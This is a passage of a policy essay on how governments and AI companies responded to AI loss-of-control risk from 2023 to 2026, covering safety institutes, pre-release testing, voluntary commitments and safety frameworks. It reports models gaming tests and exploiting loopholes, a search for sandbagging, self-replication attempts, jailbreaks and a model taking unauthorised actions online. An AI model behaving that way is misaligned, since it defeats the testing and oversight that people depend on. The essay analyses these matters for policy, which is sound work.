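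Delegates discussed stronger measures in private. One roundtable, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, dealt only with loss of control. Its summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mentions greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development and "potentially even a pause". Participants agreed that existing models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule one out in future. The declaration included none of this. Even so, after Bletchley no signatory could plausibly claim ignorance of the control problem as an excuse for any later inaction.

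### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a standing scientific assessment, chaired by Bengio. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, where companies made their safety commitments. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. Both editions reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

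The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, before the Delhi summit, and covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". They found that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

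The assessment of remedies was mixed. Developers had made it harder to extract harmful outputs from a model, but users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Existing techniques lowered failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. Bengio and colleagues recommended layering several imperfect safeguards, but made no policy recommendations. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk acting too early or too late.

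It is harder to say whether governments accepted these findings, because the expert panel gave technical feedback and endorsed no policy. There is some indication in the forewords. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, called global frameworks for managing the risks "still immature" and wrote of significant gaps in the evidence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote more about adoption and prosperity.

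### The advice on the other side

Governments also heard from people who thought this was speculative. Yann LeCun, Meta's head of AI research, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the extinction statement, and neither did Meta's leaders. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) and reported that many considered an existential threat "highly unlikely". To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace efforts to contain it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The experts' estimates of when human-level general AI would arrive ranged from 2025 to never.

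The Office also pointed out that many of those predicting such AI soon had a commercial interest in doing so, since a reputation for building powerful technology attracts investment. That is a reasonable basis for discounting Altman's and Amodei's forecasts. It applies much less to Russell and Bengio, who were academics, and it doesn't explain very well why a company would volunteer that it can't control what it hopes to build.

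Some of the reassurance is also out of date. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable thought AI systems were relatively easy to control because they needed human prompting, generally failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. By the summer of 2026, Claude models were breaking into real computer systems during tests. This removes some of the sceptics' reasons for doubting that AI could cause extinction, though it doesn't show that they were wrong.

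Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but objected to the priorities. At Bletchley, a roundtable led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford concluded that AI models already in use posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, and to make better use of the tools they already had. Ministries could start on this advice immediately, which gave it a practical advantage over Russell's and Bengio's.

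The agendas on present harms and frontier safety overlap more than the dispute over them suggests. According to the British discussion paper, a biased model is itself misaligned in a sense, since it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. But money and parliamentary time are limited, so a government could reasonably have put present harms first.

This complicates the test for neglect. A minister who did little about alignment may have given up on a problem with no known solution, listened to LeCun and concluded that there wasn't much of a problem, or decided that discrimination in hiring was more urgent. Inaction looks the same in all three cases, so we need some record of the minister's reasons to tell them apart.

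### Unsolved, but nobody said unsolvable

The warnings differed in how much hope they offered. The British discussion paper described alignment as unsolved, without promising a solution. OpenAI thought it solvable with enough computing power and four years' work, a deadline of July 2027. Russell expected that researchers would "eventually" develop provably safe AI, while Bengio asked for huge investment and only hoped for a solution. The extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration contain no view on whether the problem will be solved.

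None of this official advice or testimony called the problem unsolvable. The closest was the British drafters' remark that developers generally can't write out a complex goal completely in code. That rules out one approach to alignment, but the drafters went on to discuss others. Outside government, Leike conceded in an interview that perhaps nobody alive today could solve the whole problem of aligning superintelligence. He proposed working on an easier problem, aligning the next generation of models, and then presumably the one after that, which resembles the incremental method Lindblom described.

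The record of 2023 to 2025 can therefore test only how governments respond to a problem they are told is unsolved, not one they are told is unsolvable. Officials who hear that more research may produce an answer can take the obvious small step of funding some. If they heard that no answer can exist, they would have to choose between living with the danger and banning the technology, and no government received advice that forced that choice. Neglect of alignment in these years would be stronger evidence for the neglect hypothesis, because governments would have neglected the problem despite some hope of solving it. If they acted, we still don't know what they would have done without that hope.

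## What did the AI safety institutes do?

Britain and the United States each launched an AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit to carry out the research and testing that governments promised there. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without the power to block the models. The British and American institutes have outlasted the governments that founded them, and both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

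### Britain: from taskforce to Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models (general-purpose AI models). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June, when the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November turned it into the permanent AI Safety Institute.

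Britain's institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and can't compel a company to do anything. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain created it to monitor risks while leaving the development of frontier models unregulated. The government elected in 2024 promised to close that gap.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its research on loss of control, and five months later it launched a fund for alignment research. The new name is therefore poor evidence that Britain had dropped the unsolved problem in favour of ones that ministers found easier to explain.

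### The United States: from safety to standards

The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In March 2024, Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in its first budget. That August, the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The institute stayed open after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, converted it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist what Lutnick considered unnecessary foreign regulation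 of American companies.

The centre's publications reflected this change. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. This is useful safety information, but it could also help an American commerce secretary promote American models.

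The centre continued to test American models. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the centre had also renegotiated its two older agreements, made under Biden, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

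### Small budgets beside large ones

By 2025 the British institute had about £66 million (roughly $85 million) a year. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The institutes' budgets were small by the industry's standards. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, over ten times the American institute's first budget. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, around 80 times the British institute's annual funding.

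The comparison somewhat exaggerates the institutes' disadvantage, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Salaries are a more direct problem, because the institutes compete with the companies for staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has nevertheless recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its publication *The Alignment Project*.

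### How a pre-release test works

Practice differs between the two countries and from model to model, but a test goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on access. They usually write the terms into a memorandum of understanding, which generally has no legal force.
2. The developer provides a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The British testers send it requests through an online connection and often cannot retrain it. American developers frequently supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses a dangerous request reveals little about whether it could have fulfilled it.
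3. The testers build a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and divide a long job into steps. This matters a great deal. After two weeks of experiments, the British team's improved scaffold raised one leading model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points.
4. They run the tests. Some are questions that a computer can grade. Others ask for a full laboratory procedure, or put the model in a simulated computer network and tell it to break in. The British testers normally repeat each task ten times and average the results.
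5. People join in where automated tests are not enough. Experts try to defeat the safeguards, and in "uplift" studies researchers compare novices who can use the model with novices who have only the internet.
6. The institute gives its results to the developer and to officials. In the US, specialists from several agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.
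7. The developer decides what to do about them.

The last step is the weakest, because neither institute can order a developer to delay a release. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also had no power to stop a release when he told companies in October 2026 that if they could not adequately control the risks, "do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

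The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. In most of the American safeguard tests, publicly known tricks got the model to answer requests it should have refused. The tests did not prevent the release, and the institutes published the results four weeks after it. Holding the model back would have achieved little, because other companies' models had the same weakness.

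The second case went better. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the session and impersonate the user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to act quickly on a flaw that is easy to fix. Nobody could fix a misaligned model in a day, and it is unclear from the agreements what would happen if testing found one.

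### What the tests found

For two years, Britain's AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an overview covering more than 30 systems. The report does not name the models or companies behind most of its results, so readers can see where the industry as a whole is heading but can't tell whose product is the most dangerous.

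AI models quickly became better at hacking. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of hacking tasks suited to an apprentice. Two years later they completed about half, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could do at least one task requiring an expert with ten years' experience. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

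In biology, specialists with doctorates scored 38 percent on the institute's open-ended questions, and the best model scored roughly 61 percent. Because answering questions is different from making a weapon, the institute also tested whether models helped people without a scientific background. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who used only the internet. The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 2.8 to 7.9. Even the bottom of the range is a substantial effect, although writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out.

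The safeguard tests are probably the most useful part for policy. In every system it tested, the institute found a universal jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the safeguards of one model, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. That improvement was limited to certain developers and mostly to biological misuse. Among the models in a public competition, general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that protection depends mainly on how much work a company puts into it. Governments therefore can't simply wait for more capable models to be safer.

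A smaller part of the work concerned the control problem. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, but poor at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

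The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It found no case of a model reasoning unprompted about doing so. The o3 chemistry result doesn't contradict this, since o3 had read a note that gave it a reason to fail. But the search used an automated monitor to look for intentions that models had written down, and the institute acknowledged that the monitor could have missed a model that didn't write them down.

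These results cover models released up to October 2025, and some of the reassuring ones now look out of date. The AI Security Institute judged then that models were unlikely to replicate themselves successfully in real conditions, and it had seen little evidence of such behaviour outside controlled environments. Within a year, its testers had seen Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet. The gap between the leading models and those that anyone can download and modify has also narrowed. For hacking, the institute has since estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Governments may therefore have only half a year to act on a leading model's test results before similar abilities are freely available.

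### Paying for alignment research

In July 2025, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems safe. It began with £15 million, and its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic (Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). The project's two goals are to find ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to find ways to design systems that don't attempt them (the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*).

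By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund's total works out at about £450,000 per project. There were more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). The winners work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

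This is the clearest case in these years of a government spending money on the unsolved problem itself, but the sum is tiny. At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", and £27 million spread over 60 teams changes that only a little. Part of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. Without their contribution, taxpayers would have to pay for all the work on a problem the companies are making more urgent. Company funding need not bias the research, but it makes an independent source of funds more valuable.

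The researchers have had their grants for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the project by its results. In February the government promised a second round for that summer. The institute later announced on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. Disappointing research from the first round would have been a good reason to cancel the second, but six months was too soon to know whether the research was disappointing.

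### The international network

Ten governments and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US; China was not among them.

The network has no authority over its members or over developers. Its most practical work has been joint testing, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare their methods. This is necessary because two competent teams can get different scores from one model by wording the questions differently or allowing it more attempts, and without comparable measurements, governments will find it hard to agree on limits. The first meeting also produced more than $11 million in pledges for research on AI-generated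 content, a topic that has little to do with keeping frontier models under control.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. This name dropped "safety" too, and it describes a narrower aim. The members would work on how to measure AI systems, and each government would decide what to do about the results. That probably made it easier for the Trump administration to remain a member. The network gave up little of substance, because it had never told governments what to do.

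Some cooperation happens outside formal meetings. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts bodies similar to the British institute in ten other countries, often set up with British help. The British institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one. This shared software may well have done more than the communiqués to make test results comparable.

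### Credibility without oversight?

Critics say the institutes help the companies more than the public. A developer can announce that government scientists examined its model, which sounds like approval, even though the developer chose which version to supply and could have released the model whatever the scientists found.

Events in September 2026 support the part of this charge that concerns power. The White House was by then reviewing new American models before release, and it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share theirs with the British institute until US agencies had finished. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the second time in a month it had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), and Britain had no legal means of objecting.

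The White House reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, so it did limited practical damage, but it showed that the testing depended on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as of the companies.

Defenders of the institutes reply that they gave governments people who understood the technology, whom governments badly lacked, and that oversight was never their job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting technical talent for less than private-sector pay. A department that had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023 now has more than a hundred technical staff. The government could not have assembled such a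 team in a few weeks if it had waited for a crisis before hiring.

The experts also seem to tell ministers things that neither the ministers nor the companies would like to hear. On 29 November 2026 the British institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they had no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. While stressing their uncertainty, they said they believed AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The government published the letter the next day, which suggests that the institute's main function was not to reassure the public and that the government wanted more than reassurance from it.

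Both the expertise and the lack of oversight are therefore real. The charge that the institutes lend companies credibility is harder to settle, because it depends on whether people mistake a test for an approval. Publishing results for each named model, and stating plainly what the testers could not examine, would reduce that danger. The Trends Report increases it by keeping results anonymous, which lets every participating company share the credit without having to answer for the worst scores.

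### The five questions

| Question | British institute | US institute, later CAISI | Alignment Project | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the problem? | Partly: mostly misuse, some work on control | Partly, with more weight on national security since 2025 | Yes | Indirectly, through better measurement |
| Departure from existing policy? | Modest: a new body, no duties on companies | Modest: the same | Small: research grants | Small: meetings and joint tests |
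| Who can undo it? | Ministers; developers and Washington can also withhold models | The commerce secretary | The funders, by not paying for another round | Any member, by leaving |
| Information? | Yes, partly public | Yes, mostly unpublished | Too early to judge | Some, on testing methods |
| Effect on the next step? | Yes, clearly by late 2026 | Little public trace | None yet | Little |
| Verdict | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental | Incremental, but only just |

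Each of the four has produced information or changed what researchers and officials do, so none is symbolic. The two testing bodies differ most on the fifth question.

The institute's influence on government is unusually clear in Britain. Burnham read from the institute's letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 and then proposed four principles, including independent checks by experts who might work inside the laboratories. In the transcript, which the Labour MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham also credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative predecessor, with founding the institute. The same day, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and gave the institute the task of publishing proposed international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government's latest budget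 had added a combined £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement does not give the institute's share.

A small body learned something, and the government cited it when choosing a further step, which is close to what Lindblom described. This took three years, and so far that step consists mostly of principles and money. The letter was not the only reason for it, because a recent wave of cyberattacks, including one on Britain's pensions ministry, had also made it much easier for a prime minister to talk about AI risk.

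The American institute's conversion in June 2025 has no comparable explanation. It was the largest publicly known change to the institute, and it followed a change of president. Lutnick justified it by objecting to regulation and cited no test showing that the institute had been examining the wrong dangers. The centre's evaluations may still have influenced officials in private, especially after it began testing in classified settings.

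## Did the companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The testing institutes could examine only what companies agreed to show them. On most other questions of frontier safety, the American and British governments relied on voluntary commitments, which are legally unenforceable promises that companies make publicly to a government. Companies made the two main sets at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. As far as outsiders can tell, they have kept many of the easier promises. The hardest promise was to hold back any model they could not make safe enough, and leading companies have since loosened it.

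### The White House promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments first. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights (the parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two commitments, which most AI companies could have claimed to be meeting already, were to study AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps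 with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments barely addressed the control problem. Companies agreed to have red-teamers check whether models could copy themselves and to continue research on interpretability, but none promised to hold back a dangerous model.

The July text also limited its promises about particular models to models more powerful than any yet released, including GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had little to do under them. The September version instead applied them to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

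The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul promises

Companies had already been slow to keep an earlier promise before the Seoul summit. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

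The British and South Korean governments announced the new commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 signatories came from a wider range of countries than before and included China's Zhipu, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if it failed. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds. This was a much bigger promise than any made at the White House, because keeping it could make a company fall behind its competitors.

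But the companies would choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also allowed signatories to change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained why. A company could therefore get out of the promise by revising its approach, without technically breaking it.

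Twelve of the 20 eventual signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the Seoul agreement's deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American evaluation group METR, names six that had not (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi). IBM and Samsung also missed the deadline, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

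### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House created no way to monitor the commitments, so academics checked whether companies had kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws. They looked for evidence in material that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. All the authors discussed the rest.

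The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent, which is harder to excuse because a reward program has to be public to work. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements with the American institute.

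Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got full marks despite making no models that produced either. Every company reported what its models could do, but it would probably have done so in its advertising anyway.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and describing security measures in detail may help attackers. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 would score the same as one that started because of the White House.

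### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework begins with a threat, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon. The company decides which abilities would let a model make that threat much worse, designs tests for them, and states which safeguards it will need if a model passes the tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. Like Anthropic's lower threshold, it covers models that could meaningfully help novices make known weapons. OpenAI measures that help against what novices could have done with the tools of 2021. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have strong security around its weights, and must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A group of OpenAI leaders advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a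 committee of the board oversees the decision.

A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards for this level and promises to "halt further development" until it has.

Anthropic has shown that a voluntary commitment can work. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make biological weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards its policy required. These include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic later said it had developed them to comply with its policy. That is the company's own account, but the classifiers exist and took resources, so the commitment probably did change its conduct.

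This threat had a known remedy. By contrast, a company that fears losing control of a model can specify when it must act, but has no reliable method to prescribe as the response.

### Grading the frameworks

The organisation SaferAI quantified this weakness in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

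Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The standard was deliberately demanding, and nuclear engineers had decades to develop theirs. The youth of the AI industry might therefore explain some of the low scores, but not all of them, because a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

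Stelling and colleagues found the safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research directions instead. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and most did not make clear who would make the final decision on a pause.

The two studies share eight companies:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
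|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns measure different things, so the lower percentages in the second do not show a decline. The companies rank in a similar order in both, perhaps because the higher-ranked ones take safety more seriously. They may also employ more people to write about it, since companies scored points in both studies for producing documents.

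A company's written framework can be better or worse than its practice. Meta's framework narrowly outscored Google DeepMind's here because it was more explicit, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considered other evidence, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests.

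### Rewriting the promises

Companies have repeatedly revised their frameworks. An incrementalist would welcome this if the changes follow from experience, but companies can also use revisions to escape promises that have become hard to keep.

OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. After it rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and perhaps even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. Both descriptions have some basis. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to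 misaligned models inside the company, but criticised it for not stating how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

xAI's case looks worse. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. In August xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

Anthropic made the most debated change, in February 2026. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the harder safeguards, including security strong enough to stop hackers working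 for most governments, moved into the second category.

Anthropic's main reason was that it could not make the world safe alone. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic (2026) also said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American federal government had mostly turned to competitiveness instead.

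In exchange, Anthropic promised to report on its models' overall risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. It described the goals as "not hard commitments".

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that it found reasonable itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, though he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that it was binding itself.

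According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the escape clause in Anthropic's promise to pause covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise had therefore been conditional for some time, but Anthropic did little to correct people who thought it was unconditional.

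They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They also object that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

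That seems right about honesty, but it is bad news for the Seoul agreement. Anthropic, whose framework was rated highest of the twelve, concluded that it could not promise on its own to keep risks below a fixed level. It explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. The explanation amounts to saying that the promise works only if everyone keeps it, and a voluntary promise can't ensure that. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes a related criticism of clauses that let a company lower its safeguards when a rival does. The clauses are transparent, but they relax commitments and do nothing to reduce the harm if the rival's model proves dangerous.

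In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met one of its new goals, on automated red-teaming, almost three months early (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). It had set the goal and judged the result itself. On 10 November it stated in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

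Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to do so. The pause is narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release, and the company can end it at any time. Still, it suggests that a framework's text does not reliably predict what a company will do under pressure, which may be more or less than it promised.

### Drafts of law, or a substitute for it?

Supporters see voluntary commitments as drafts of later laws. Companies try out a practice and find out what it costs, and legislators then make it compulsory. This is close to Lindblom's method, and there is good evidence that it happened. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all call for large developers to have safety frameworks (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Anthropic says that its policy helped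 inform all three. The company has an interest in saying so, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI (2026)).

Laws based on voluntary commitments can inherit their weaknesses, however. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised only to "consider" a pause, it would be hard to show that it had broken its promise. The fine may even encourage developers to make vague promises, because precise ones are the easiest to break.

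The opposing view is that voluntary promises delay legislation by letting ministers and executives appear to have dealt with the problem. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Britain still relied on voluntary access to models in late 2026.

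Delays matter more when nothing else is in place. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, including American medical-device regulation and the EU AI Act. It found that voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six, and they applied to the most capable systems.

But the timing doesn't fit well with the theory that the promises delayed regulation. President Biden issued his executive order, with compulsory reporting, about three months after the first White House promises. California, where several of the most important signatories have their headquarters, passed its law 16 months after the Seoul commitments. Congress passed no comparable law, and the promises may have made it easier not to act, but it had plenty of other reasons. The record supports the view that the promises shaped later laws much better than the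 view that they delayed them. We can't rule out that legislators would have acted sooner, or more boldly, without the promises.

### The five questions

| Question | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
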